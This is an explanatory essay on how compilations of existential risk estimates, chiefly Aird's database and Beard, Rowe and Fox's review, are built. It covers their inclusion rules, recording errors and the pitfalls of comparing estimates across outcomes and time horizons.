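# Compilations of existential risk estimates: how they are built and whether they mislead

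## What are these compilations, and why were they made?

A compilation of existential risk estimates is a list, usually a spreadsheet or the appendix to a paper, of the probabilities that various people have given for human extinction and similarly final disasters. Each entry records who made the estimate, when, what it covered and the probability given. The estimates come from philosophers, natural scientists, forecasters and groups of survey respondents. In 1996, for example, the philosopher John Leslie gave humanity perhaps a 70% chance of avoiding extinction over the next five centuries. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees put the odds that present civilisation would last the century at "no better than fifty-fifty".

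There are two main compilations. One is the appendix to Beard, Rowe and Fox's *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (2020). The other is a public spreadsheet that Michael Aird, then a researcher at the organisation Convergence Analysis, announced on 15 April 2020 in *Database of existential risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The forum is a message board for people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good.

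The entries concern events of different severity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, which *Existential Risk* restates, covers both human extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential for a desirable future. A collapse from which humanity never recovers would count, even if many people survived. A global catastrophe can be far milder, because humanity may recover from it. Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, reports that the book's editors set the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Humanity recovered from the Second World War, which passed that threshold several times over.

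Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires by counting past fires. Nobody can estimate the risk of human extinction this way, because it has never happened, and nobody would be left to record it if it had. Researchers call this second problem the anthropic shadow. Observers will always find that their own species has survived, however dangerous its past was. Short records are also a problem for events that are merely rare. Beard and colleagues imagine an asteroid of a certain size that has a 0.004 chance of striking Earth in any year. The chance of seeing no strike in 100 years of records is 0.996 to the power of 100, or about 67%, so most such records would lead people to underestimate the risk.

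History puts an upper limit on the risk from some hazards. Aird (2020) lists an estimate by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out the species each year, its chance of lasting that long would have been less than one in a million, so the yearly risk from nature is almost certainly lower. This helps in estimating the risk from volcanoes and asteroids, but not from nuclear weapons, which have existed for about eighty years, or from engineered viruses.

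People interpret a figure like 19% in two ways. On the frequentist view, a probability describes how often something happens. A geologist can estimate the yearly probability of a supervolcanic eruption this way, by dividing the number of eruptions in the rock record by the number of years the record covers. On the subjective or Bayesian view, a probability is a person's degree of belief. Rees's fifty-fifty estimate is of this kind, since it isn't based on a count of past civilisations.

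People can still revise a subjective probability in response to evidence. They start from a prior, the probability they assigned before seeing the evidence, and update it using Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the prior odds by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose one person starts at 1% and another at 20%, and both learn a fact that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. The first moves to about 2% and the second to about 33%. In most sciences, further evidence would bring their estimates close together. Evidence about extinction is scarce, so Beard and colleagues consider the choice of prior disproportionately important in this field.

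The compilations mix both kinds of number. When a reader asked about this in the comments on *Database of existential risk estimates*, Aird replied that many sources had not made clear which kind they were using. He had generally treated the figures as Bayesian, though some seemed to start from past frequencies, such as those for natural hazards in *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Beard and colleagues also use the two notions interchangeably, explaining that they are interested in the quality of the methods.

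### The 2008 survey

Much of the demand for compilations goes back to a single questionnaire. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an informal survey of participants at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford on 17–20 July 2008. They gave their best guesses at the chance of eight kinds of disaster before 2100, each at three levels of severity, and at the overall chance of extinction. The medians were as follows.

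| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
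| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

Readers can get very different estimates depending on which column they quote. The natural pandemic figure is 1,200 times higher in the first column than in the last.

Sandberg and Bostrom asked readers to take these numbers "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, though they noted that some blanks might have meant zero. They also expected cognitive biases to have affected the answers, including the availability heuristic (judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind) and unpacking bias (giving a higher total when an event is split into named parts). Their list of eight hazards was not meant to be complete. It omitted climate change, and several respondents added climate-induced disasters or a totalitarian world government.

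They did not give the number of participants. Beard and colleagues put it at 13 in their appendix, and Aird repeats that figure in a footnote. If all 13 answered the question about overall extinction, the median is the seventh-largest answer, so the well-known 19% is one participant's guess. People who attend a conference on global catastrophic risk are also unlikely to be representative of any wider group.

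None of this stopped the number from travelling. In *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, a question on the forum from before Aird's spreadsheet existed, the asker had been telling people "~10% or 5–19%" and listed four sources for it. The first was the 2008 survey. The second was the Stern Review, a 2007 report on the economics of climate change, which used 0.1% a year as an upper-bound modelling assumption for extinction risk, equivalent to 9.5% over a century. The third was an article on the news site Vox that referred back to the survey, and the fourth a 2016 report on global catastrophic risks that referred back to the survey and to Stern. Four sources thus came down to one informal poll and one assumption in an economic report. (Aird later kept the Stern figure out of his spreadsheet, because nobody had meant it as an estimate.)

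### The review and the spreadsheet

SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox made the first systematic collection to find out how researchers had arrived at their estimates and how good their methods were. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, they compiled it between 2017 and 2020, presented an early version at a Cambridge conference in 2018 and published it alongside their paper in the journal *Futures*. The appendix covers 67 quantified claims across 13 kinds of hazard. Beard and colleagues used a deliberately broad definition of existential risk that includes extinction, the collapse of civilisation and any major catastrophe that people commonly associate with these. Their main complaint was that people in the field kept citing claims from badly executed studies when sounder estimates were available.

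Aird focused on the people who use these estimates. He was willing to bet that most readers of his post had seen an extinction estimate from the 2008 survey, and he believed those estimates had influenced his own change of career. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, had referred to the survey in three articles. But the survey was twelve years old, and Aird quotes an earlier criticism by Millett and Snyder-Beattie that its estimates were "likely highly subjective and unreliable". They pointed out that the survey didn't correct for response bias, which arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't, and that respondents hadn't been calibrated beforehand, meaning trained until the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time.

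Aird thought this did harm in two ways. People had very little information when deciding which dangers to work on, or whether to work on existential risk at all. They were also exposed to anchoring, where the first number a person sees biases their later judgements towards it, and to information cascades, where people adopt an opinion because others seem to hold it, and mistake repetition for confirmation. He expected the same thing to happen again, perhaps for another dozen years, with Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe by 2120.

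His remedy was to supply more numbers. Readers who saw a variety of estimates would be anchored in different directions, which he hoped would partly cancel out, and they would notice how far apart some of the estimates were. He did not think the numbers were good, and he listed several reasons to distrust them: there are no past extinctions to learn from, many estimates are quick guesses, it is often unclear what a given figure refers to, and the people who offer one tend to be those who already worry most. But he thought they were probably better than nothing, and better than a word like "plausible". For readers who preferred to form their own view first, he put a blank version of the list, with the questions but no answers, before the database in his post.

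He began his list without knowing of the Cambridge review. When he found it, he wondered whether his list was still useful and decided that it was. He had seen the 2008 figures many times but had never seen most of the estimates in the review's appendix. Beard and colleagues did not include Ord's estimates or a range of others, possibly because these came from informal sources such as 80,000 Hours articles. So he merged the two lists. In a later comment on his own post, he called it "kind of crazy" that nothing much like the database had existed before, given how little work it took and that he had first heard of effective altruism less than two years earlier.

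One colleague at Convergence Analysis welcomed the project but worried in the comments that more estimates can do harm if poor ones swamp better ones. Aird's hope also depends on the anchors coming from different sources, since otherwise they won't cancel out. To show how far the early list met that condition, the table below counts its entries as of 20 May 2020, five weeks after the launch, and how many of them Aird marked as already present in the Cambridge appendix.

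| Part of the spreadsheet | Entries | Also in Beard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 12 | 8 |
| AI | 9 | 3 |
| Biological hazards | 9 | 6 |
| Nanotechnology | 4 | 3 |
| Nuclear war and terrorism | 9 | 4 |
| Climate change | 4 | 1 |
| Natural hazards other than pandemics | 7 | 3 |
| Miscellaneous | 10 | 3 |
| Effects of possible actions | 3 | 0 |
| *Main sheet, total* | *67* | *31* |
| Conditional estimates | 6 | 1 |
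| Less extreme outcomes | 6 | 0 |
| *All sheets* | *79* | *32* |

The main sheet has 67 entries and the Cambridge review has 67 claims, but the match is a coincidence, as fewer than half of the entries overlap. The conditional estimates are on a separate sheet because they give the probability of a catastrophe assuming something else happens first, such as a nuclear war.

Three sources supply 37 of the 67 entries. Ord accounts for 18, of which 17 come from *The Precipice* and one from a podcast interview. Another 10 come from a 2015 report by Pamlin and Armstrong for the Global Challenges Foundation, and 9 are the extinction medians of the 2008 survey. The survey and *The Precipice*, the two works whose influence Aird most wanted to dilute, together supply 26 entries. Aird did widen the choice considerably, especially for total risk, where eleven estimators appear. For many single hazards,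 though, a reader in 2020 would have found the same three sources and only a handful of others.

The spreadsheet continued to change after that, but its front page dates the last update to 1 May 2023, more than three years ago. Aird still invites suggestions there, writes that he has come to see various ways of improving the spreadsheet, and offers to replace it with a link to a better version if somebody builds one. He had tried out the improvements in a separate database of nuclear risk estimates. In his slides for a talk about that project, *Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates*, he lists common problems in the field, including that collections "miss many things & aren't updated".

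Most other lists are narrower or less careful. An October 2021 copy of Wikipedia's article *Global catastrophic risk* reprints the 2008 survey's extinction figures and adds a few other estimates, including Leslie's. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* has 25 rows on AI alone, including estimates that several people, such as Joseph Carlsmith and Katja Grace, published after 2020. Its editors last changed it in December 2023 and still label it an early draft. But its editors say it draws heavily on Aird's database, and its rows for Ord, Christiano and Fodor, for example, repeat entries that Aird had collected by May 2020.

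## What gets into a compilation, and how is it recorded?

Beard, Rowe and Fox wanted to judge the methods behind existential risk estimates, while Aird wanted to give people numbers to use when choosing what to work on, so they had different rules about what to include. A calculation about laboratory accidents can be as useful for studying methods as a guess about extinction, so Beard and colleagues included both. They also included claims that don't specify how bad an event would be, provided the event features in scenarios that interest researchers in the field. They warn that in such cases "the severity of the event is still to be determined".

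Rowe and Beard (2018) describe their search in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, an earlier version of the review. They started from a list of resources that Bruce Schneier compiled in 2015, the bibliography of Pamlin and Armstrong's report, and an early version of the Doomsday Database, a semi-automated tool for finding relevant publications. They then followed up the works cited and asked colleagues in Cambridge and elsewhere. Apart from the semi-automated tool, these routes lead mostly to work that people in the field already know about.

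Rowe and Beard wrote up each claim under three headings: source, probability and methodology. Their first entry, on a 2008 paper by Martin Hellman about nuclear deterrence, takes up about a page. Hellman counted three events in 50 years that might have started a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962, which is 6% a year. He put the chance of such an event becoming a full crisis at one in three, the chance of a crisis leading to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10–50%, and the chance of that use leading to full-scale war also at 10–50%. Multiplying these gives 0.02% to 0.5% a year. Rowe and Beard add that Hellman seems to have left out other candidates, such as the Berlin crisis of 1961, because he didn't want to sound alarmist. The entry shows which parts of the estimate are counts and which are opinions, and a spreadsheet row has little room for that detail.

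Hellman's number is a probability of nuclear war, and Rowe and Beard point out that only some nuclear wars would cause a nuclear winter. Many of the other claims they collected also concern events short of extinction. One is a 4% yearly chance of a pandemic, based on roughly ten influenza pandemics in 250 years. Another is a 61% chance of nuclear war during the first 66 years of the nuclear age, which is an estimate about the past. The 2020 appendix also contains return rates, which give the average time between events of a given size. An asteroid strike with a return rate of 10,000 years has about a 0.01% chance of happening in any year.

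Aird's criteria were much stricter. His main sheet takes estimates of existential risk, of extinction risk, or of how much something lowers the expected value of the future. That expected value is the value of every possible future weighted by its probability, so a 10% chance of losing half of humanity's potential lowers it by 5%. A second sheet holds conditional estimates, and a third holds "less extreme" outcomes, such as a nuclear war, a pandemic on the scale of the Spanish flu, or a catastrophe that kills more than a billion people. He left out the review's return rates, and in the comments on *Database of existential risk estimates* he explained that he objected less to their format than to what they described. They were mostly rates of events like asteroid impacts of a certain size, which might not cause an existential catastrophe.

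Aird put few entries on the third sheet because he thought such estimates were easier to find elsewhere and further from his main concern. Instead, he listed by number the claims in the Cambridge appendix that would belong there. By his list, 33 of the review's 67 claims concern only lesser events, so it is wrong to cite the review as a collection of 67 estimates of existential risk.

Aird was unsure about five more claims because he hadn't read the sources. Four of them are about particle physics experiments, and the notes in Beard and colleagues show that one comes from a 1999 paper on a clearly extinction-level question, "Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?" The main sheet has no separate entry for physics experiments, so a whole hazard is missing because of unfinished reading, and a reader could easily conclude that nobody had estimated the risk.

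Ten other claims come from Pamlin and Armstrong, who give two numbers for each hazard. The lower one is for "infinite impact", meaning that civilisation collapses and never recovers, or that everyone dies. The higher one is for the "infinite threshold", an event that could start a chain leading to that outcome. For nuclear war in the next 100 years, Rowe and Beard report 5% for the threshold and 0.005% for the impact. For a global pandemic, the figures are 5% and 0.0001%. Rowe and Beard print both numbers together, but Aird puts only the lower one on his main sheet, because his rule excludes estimates for possible triggers. Two people looking up Pamlin and Armstrong's pandemic estimate in different compilations can therefore come away with figures 50,000 times apart.

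Beard and colleagues, the Cambridge team, also excluded some estimates. They left out a 2017 paper whose result depends on the unknown number of civilisations near us that have reached our level of development, a model of nuclear war scenarios that gave no overall probability, and an estimate by Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel that was only meant to illustrate a method. They were less strict about where a number had appeared. Their sources include an unpublished study by David Manheim and a forecast of nuclear war by a team of "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. The forecast data were not public, and the review cites them through a comment by Carl Shulman in the same forum thread where the asker had been quoting "5–19%". Since the review accepted sources like these, informality can't be the whole reason it missed so many of the estimates that Aird found.

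### The columns

Aird's main sheet has eight columns. They give the estimator, the date, what the person was estimating, the estimate, the source, whether Aird had properly read that source, whether the Cambridge appendix includes the estimate, and other notes. (The May 2020 copy has five more, which convert some entries to yearly and century figures and give them weights. Another user probably added these.)

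The third column is often the most useful, because Aird usually quotes the estimator there. He converts every estimate to a percentage, sometimes with a little rounding, and puts the original form in brackets, so Ord's total reads "~17% (~1 in 6)". In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) conclude that the yearly risk from natural causes is likely to be below 1 in 87,000, or about 0.00115%. Aird has "likely less than 0.001%", which is slightly lower than their limit. The difference is too small to matter, but the column headed "What is their estimate?" lists this upper limit next to people's best guesses.

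The notes column often changes the meaning of the number beside it, so people who copy only the estimate column lose important context. The AI researcher Rohin Shah has an entry of about 5% for existential catastrophe caused by AI acting against humans, but in the notes Aird says he thinks Shah raised this to about 9% in 2020. The entry for the forecasting site Metaculus gives a median of 1% and a mean of 8% for human extinction by 2100, as of 3 July 2019. Forecasters there can change their answers at any time, so the entry shows only what they predicted as of that date.

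The separate sheets can split one line of reasoning into several entries. Ord told an interviewer that he put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 5%, and the chance of such a war ending humanity's potential at 2%, which gives his total of 0.1%. The 0.1% is on the main sheet, the 2% on the conditional sheet and the 5% on the "less extreme" sheet. His 10% for AI is also a product, of 50% and 20%, and Aird splits it in the same way. Ord's two calculations therefore make up six of the 79 entries in the May 2020 copy. Splitting them lets readers see the steps and disagree with one, but it makes the number of entries a poor guide to the number of opinions in the database.

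### What counts as an estimate?

The two compilations disagree most clearly about the Stern Review's figure. The Review's economists needed a discount rate, which sets how much less weight to give to later benefits. One reason to discount them is that humanity might not be around to enjoy them, so the economists assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. Aird left this assumption out, but Rowe and Beard list it under climate change as a 10% probability of human extinction by the end of the century. At 0.1% a year, the chance from 2006 to 2100 is 9.0%. In the 2020 paper, Beard and colleagues group the Stern figure with Rees's fifty-fifty estimate as an individual opinion about extinction given without clear reasoning.

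Aird's decision seems the better one, partly because of an argument in the 2018 paper. Rowe and Beard distinguish claims used "in context", to assign resources against a risk, from claims used "out of context", for example to set a discount rate, and warn that the second kind are easy to misapply. They also describe a later 10% figure by Hellman as an "out of context" version of his earlier work. That figure no longer has its own entry in the 2020 numbering, but Stern's does. Still, the decision hardly affects the range of estimates a reader sees. Leaving aside two yearly figures, Aird's entries for total risk run from 1% to 50%, so another 10% would fall well inside that range.

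Aird did not apply his own test strictly. He kept a figure from 80,000 Hours, that $100 billion of spending might reduce extinction risk by one percentage point, although he writes that he isn't sure whether it was a genuine guess or "purely for the sake of illustration". Yet he left out Andrew Critch's 99.99% bet that an asteroid won't cause human extinction this century, because he thought Critch had only said it to make a point. He also kept Paul Christiano's estimate that the risk of failing to align AI lowers the expected value of the future by about 10%. Christiano had said "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number," but including the estimate fits the test, since he was at least trying to express what he believed.

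Aird lists Critch's bet in a sheet of sources he considered but left out, with a reason for each. Few compilations include such a sheet, and it is very useful because readers can check whether they would have decided differently. The sheet also lists a survey of 395 people in the United States, whose median estimates of the chance of human extinction were 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. Aird left the survey out because he was less interested in the general public's views. Including it would have changed little, because its 5% estimate for a century lies between the philosopher Will MacAskill's 1% and Ord's 17%.

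In *The Precipice*, Ord explains that his one in six estimate already allows for people responding to the dangers, and that it would have been much higher if they carried on as before. He compares this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expects humanity to remove in time. Aird considered reading this as a 2 in 6 risk under business as usual, but decided that Ord may have meant it as "somewhat poetic", so he left the total-risk part of his conditional sheet empty. Beard and colleagues generally assume that every claim describes a world where people keep reducing risks about as much as they did when the claim appeared. Ord's estimate would not have fit this assumption, because he expects those efforts to increase.

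Some sources give no number. A reader suggested adding the physicist Frank Tipler, whom William Poundstone quotes in *The Doomsday Calculation* as expecting humans to be wiped out this century. Aird added the quotation but left the estimate cell empty. Tipler's statement could be read as a chance above 50%, but in the comments on *Database of existential risk estimates* Aird says that people who say "I think X will happen" may only mean that others should pay more attention to it. He also wondered whether Tipler meant extinction or just the end of civilisation as we know it. Leaving the cell empty was sensible, because any number would have been Aird's own, and a high one.

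Conversely, Aird left out some numbers that the AI researcher Adam Gleave gave in an interview, because it was unclear what they measured. Gleave was answering a question about the chance that advanced AI "poses a significant risk of harm". Aird couldn't tell whether the answer was the chance that harm occurs or the chance that a risk exists, or how much harm the question referred to. He did include two of Gleave's other answers from the interview on the "less extreme" sheet. One is a chance of about 10% that making AI safe is as hard as the most pessimistic AI safety researchers believe.

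He also left out forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive because, as he told a commenter, they aren't direct estimates of the chance of a catastrophe. But the "less extreme" sheet includes one such forecast, Ord's estimate of a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity in the next century, presumably because it is part of Ord's reasoning about catastrophe.

### Numbers that the curator worked out

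Several of the percentages in the database never appeared in the original sources, because Aird calculated them. The table shows five cases.

| Estimator | What the source gives | What Aird entered | What he did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie | A chance "perhaps as high as 70 percent" of avoiding extinction for five centuries | At or above 30% | Subtracted from 100% |
| Armstrong | Chances of surviving AI of two-thirds, 60% and 50% | "50, 40, or 33%" | Subtracted from 100% |
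| Duda | 0.5–10% and about 20%, for extreme climate change | About 0.1–2% | Multiplied |
| McIntyre | 2–20% and 30%, for a significant nuclear war | 0.6–6% | Multiplied |
| Ord | "Something like a tenth" of total risk would disappear without a great-power war | About 1.7 percentage points | Took a tenth of one in six |

Leslie's wording is somewhat ambiguous. Aird treats 70% as the most that Leslie would allow for survival, which makes 30% the least he would allow for extinction. But Leslie may have been giving a rough best guess, in which case the entry should read "about 30%". Aird recorded a similar statement by Rees differently. Rees's phrase "no better than fifty-fifty" is more clearly an upper limit on survival, but Aird entered a plain 50%. He also left Rees's figure as a chance that civilisation survives, although most of the rows around it are chances of disaster. This won't mislead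 a reader about the size of the number, since a 50% chance of survival is also a 50% chance of disaster.

Two other entries for total risk are more likely to mislead. One is Ord's 50%, his estimate of the chance that humanity avoids every existential catastrophe and achieves something close to the best future open to it. The other is 5%, from a 1993 paper by the astrophysicist Richard Gott. He argued that humanity has a 95% chance of lasting between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. The remaining 5% covers both early extinction and an extremely long future. Beard and colleagues correctly put the chance of early extinction at 2.5% in their text. Someone who read only Aird's estimate column, and not the description next to it, would see a figure twice as high.

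Aird's multiplications affect the results more. They use figures from career guides that Roman Duda and Peter McIntyre wrote for 80,000 Hours. The two numbers in each case appear to be the chance of the event and the share of humanity's potential that it would destroy. If so, their product is the kind of estimate the main sheet is meant to collect. Aird warns beside both products that he may be misinterpreting the author, and he suspects that McIntyre's period of 200 years is a typing error for 100. Duda's product, 2%, is the highest estimate for climate change and 20 times Ord's 0.1% for existential catastrophe from it. Because that hazard has only four entries, this one uncertain calculation strongly affects how dangerous climate change looks. The guides also suggest how much of the loss a major effort could prevent, but Aird left those figures out because he wasn't sure what they meant.

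A percentage can also be ambiguous. Ord said in an interview that climate change as a "risk factor", something that makes other catastrophes more likely, might account for "between about 0.1% and 1%". This could mean 0.1–1 percentage points of extra risk, or 0.1–1% of his total of one in six, which is about 0.017–0.17 points. Aird chose the first reading, which gives a figure six times larger. Ord had said that this effect was bigger than the direct risk from climate change, which he put at 0.1%, and Aird thought that only made sense on the first reading. He explains the choice in the notes so that others can check it.

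### Entries taken from the other compilation

Aird's compilation has a column for whether he had properly read each source himself. Seven of the twelve entries for total risk are marked "No". These are the estimates from Leslie, Rees, Metaculus, Bostrom, Gott, Wells and Simpson. The main sheet has 21 "No" entries in all, and every one is also in the Cambridge appendix. Another four are marked "Sort-of". The two compilations share 31 entries, and Aird had properly read the sources for only ten of them, which are the nine medians from the 2008 survey and one survey of AI researchers. So when the two compilations agree, the second is rarely a check on the first.

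Aird could correct the review when he had read the source. According to Aird, the review's appendix says that the 2008 survey gave "no time frame" for its predictions about individual hazards. Beside each of the eight entries, he notes that he thinks this is wrong but isn't certain. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) supports him by describing the survey as asking about disasters "before 2100", and the survey's own report also gives that time frame. If the review had been right, nobody could have compared these eight entries with the other estimates for this century.

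Mistakes could get through when Aird hadn't read the source. The entry for a 2017 paper by Millett and Snyder-Beattie gives the yearly probability of an existential catastrophe "arising from a global pandemic" as between 0.0000016% and 0.008%. Aird guessed that this meant natural pandemics, perhaps including accidental releases. Rowe and Beard's account shows that the figure is about research on dangerous pathogens. Millett and Snyder-Beattie started from an estimate that accidents in American laboratories have a 0.002–0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover the rest of the world, which gave 0.016–0.8%. Then they assumed that one in 10,000 such pandemics would be an existential catastrophe.

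The result is 0.0000016% to 0.00008% a year. The database has the same lower end, but its upper end is 100 times too high. The mistake could have happened in the review's appendix or in the spreadsheet. Taken at face value, the database's upper end comes to about 0.8% over a century, which is 80 times Ord's figure for natural pandemics, the hazard Aird thought it described.

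## Do the entries measure the same thing?

Most entries don't measure the same thing. Aird warns on the front page of his database that the estimates within a category mostly concern slightly different things, and his slides *Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates* list combining such estimates as a common mistake. The mistake is easy to make with the total-risk entries, where Ord's 17% and the 2008 survey's 19% are in adjacent rows. Ord's figure is the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120, and the survey's is the chance of extinction by 2100.

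Entries under one heading can differ in outcome, time horizon, the estimator's assumptions about how people will respond to the danger, and whether the estimate is conditional. The table sorts the twelve total-risk entries in the May 2020 copy by these four differences and adds an estimate Ord gave in an interview. "Not recorded" means the spreadsheet gives no assumption, though the original source may.

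| Estimator | Estimate | Outcome | Time horizon | Response assumed | Conditional? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | About 17% | Existential catastrophe | By 2120 | The efforts he expects | No |
| Ord (interview) | About 33% | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | Business as usual | Yes |
| 2008 survey | 19% | Extinction | Before 2100 | Not recorded | No |
| MacAskill | 1% | Existential catastrophe | 21st century | Not recorded | No |
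| 80,000 Hours | 3% or more | Extinction | "Next century" | Not recorded | No |
| Leslie | 30% or more | Extinction | 500 years | Not recorded | No |
| Rees | 50% | End of present civilisation | To 2100 | Not recorded | No |
| Metaculus | Median 1%, mean 8% | No living humans | On 1 January 2100 | Not recorded | No |
| Bostrom | 25% or more | "Existential disaster" | None given | Not recorded | No |
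| Gott | 5% | Humanity ends early or lasts extremely long | Under 5,100 or over 7.8 million years | Not recorded | No |
| Wells | 0.3–0.4% | Extinction | One year | Not recorded | No |
| Simpson | 0.2% | Global catastrophe | One year | Not recorded | No |
| Ord | 50% | Humanity avoids every existential catastrophe and fulfils its potential | All time | Not recorded | No |

### Different outcomes

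Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so a person's estimate for existential catastrophe should be at least as high as their estimate for extinction over the same period. Ord puts existential catastrophe at 17%, so his estimate for extinction should be 17% or less, but we can't tell how much less.

Ord's estimate of extinction risk could be much lower than his total for existential risk. AI accounts for more than half of that total, and in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he explained that he wasn't claiming AI is an extinction risk. He thought an AI that went badly wrong might keep people alive because they would be the most interesting thing it had access to. This would still be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have lost control of its future. The 2008 survey's 5% for AI, by contrast, covers only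 extinction. The difference is easy to miss, and earlier in the same interview Wiblin introduced Ord's figures as the chances of each hazard causing human extinction.

Rees estimated the odds that our present civilisation will survive the century, so a collapse followed by a recovery would count as a failure for Rees but not as an existential catastrophe for Ord. To turn Rees's figure into a chance of existential catastrophe, we would need to know how likely survivors are to recover. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9% and others at 10%, and that there is very little information to settle it. If all of Rees's 50% were collapses that left survivors, the chance of a permanent collapse would be 0.05% on the first view and 45% on the second.

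It is unclear whether Simpson's entry estimates the risk of extinction or of a global catastrophe. Aird notes that Beard and colleagues seem to treat it as an estimate of extinction, while the sentence they quote refers to "a global catastrophic risk of 0.2% per year". They may still be right, because Simpson's title refers to the doomsday argument, a statistical argument that infers how long humanity is likely to last from our position in its history. His rate also comes to about 18% a century, which would be strangely low for disasters that kill 10 million people, since the Spanish flu and the Second World War both did so within thirty years.

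Paul Christiano's 10% is a loss of expected value, not the probability of an event. A 10% chance of losing everything would produce this figure, and so would a certain loss of one tenth. Only the first involves an existential catastrophe, so readers can't infer the probability of catastrophe from the figure alone. Aird notes in the comments on *Database of existential risk estimates* that few people frame their estimates this way.

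Two people who expect the same events can still give different estimates of existential risk. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves rejects defining existential catastrophe simply as human extinction, partly because humanity is bound to go extinct eventually. Extinction after a long and flourishing history needn't be an existential catastrophe, so the definition has to refer to what humanity could have achieved, which requires a judgement about which futures are desirable. *Existential Risk Assessment* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) raises a related concern, that people use terms like "existential catastrophe" both to describe events and to evaluate them. If two forecasters both expect a stable world government that lasts for a million years, but one thinks it would waste humanity's potential and the other thinks it would fulfil it, their estimates of existential risk would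 be very far apart.

### Different time horizons

A 0.3% chance per year is much higher than a 3% chance per century, so estimates over different periods need converting before anyone compares them. The usual method assumes that the risk is the same every year. If the yearly risk is r, the chance of surviving T years is (1 − r)^T. An estimator who gives a probability p over T years is therefore saying that (1 − r)^T = 1 − p, which makes the yearly risk

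r = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T).

The probability over some other period of T′ years is

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)^(T′/T).

For Leslie, p is 30%, T is 500 and T′ is 100. The chance of surviving one century is 0.7^(100/500), or 0.931, so the chance of extinction per century is 6.9%. Dividing 30% by five gives 6%, which is too low because each century's risk applies only if humanity has survived the earlier ones. Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk* says that Leslie's estimate is equivalent to "around 9% per century, on average", which neither method produces. Spreading the 30% over four centuries would give 8.5%, so the 9% may come from counting four centuries instead of five.

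The largest errors come from comparing yearly figures with figures for a century. David Denkenberger estimated that the risk of full-scale nuclear war reduces humanity's long-term potential by about 0.29% per year. Anders Sandberg adapted his model and got 0.051%. The nuclear section of Aird's spreadsheet lists both numbers near Ord's 0.1% for existential catastrophe from nuclear war by 2120. Someone who reads only the estimate column will think Sandberg puts the risk at half of Ord's figure. But over a century, Sandberg's yearly loss adds up to 5%, or 50 times Ord's figure, and Denkenberger's to 25%, or 250 times.

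Estimates with the same end date can also cover different periods. Rees's 2003 odds for the century covered 97 years, while the 2008 survey's estimates covered 92. The time left until 2100 shrinks after an estimate is published. If the survey's 19% was right and the yearly risk has stayed constant, the chance of extinction between now and 2100 is a little under 16%, but people who quote the survey today still say 19%.

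Estimators also date catastrophes differently. Ord counts a catastrophe from the point of no return, when humanity loses its potential, even if the deaths come much later. For an asteroid, this would be the last moment when people could still have launched a deflection mission or stored enough food. Climate change could pass that point decades or centuries before its worst effects. The Metaculus question is whether anyone is alive on 1 January 2100. A disaster that became unstoppable in 2090 and killed the last person in 2110 would count for Ord but not for Metaculus. No conversion formula can correct for this difference.

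### When the yearly risk changes

The formula works well for hazards whose long-run rate is stable, such as supervolcanic eruptions. It is unreliable for hazards that people expect to appear, peak or be solved, and those hazards make up most of the total risk in many estimates.

Ord's own entries imply that the risk per century will fall steeply. If it stayed at one in six, humanity's chance of surviving would be 48% after four centuries and 16% after ten. But Ord gives humanity a 50% chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe for all time and also fulfilling its potential. For both estimates to hold, the risk in the whole of the future after 2120 can't be more than about 40%. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he expects the present period of high risk to last a handful of centuries at most, because humanity will either reduce the risk or fail to survive it. With a risk of only 1%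 per century, he added, such a period could go on for a very long time.

Leslie's 6.9% also assumes that the risk stays level from century to century. If the risk instead halves every century, his 30% over five centuries implies about 17% in the first, which is Ord's figure. Leslie and Ord could therefore agree about the next hundred years or differ by a factor of more than two, and we can't tell which from the 30% alone.

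For some hazards, people have good reason to think that the next century will be unlike the average one. The chance of an asteroid at least 10 kilometres wide hitting Earth in an average century is about 1 in 1.5 million. According to Ord, astronomers believe they have found all four asteroids of that size whose orbits come near Earth's, and have calculated that none of them will hit us in the next hundred years. He puts the risk for this century at no more than a hundredth of the average. Applying the formula to the long-run rate would therefore give an answer at least 100 times too high.

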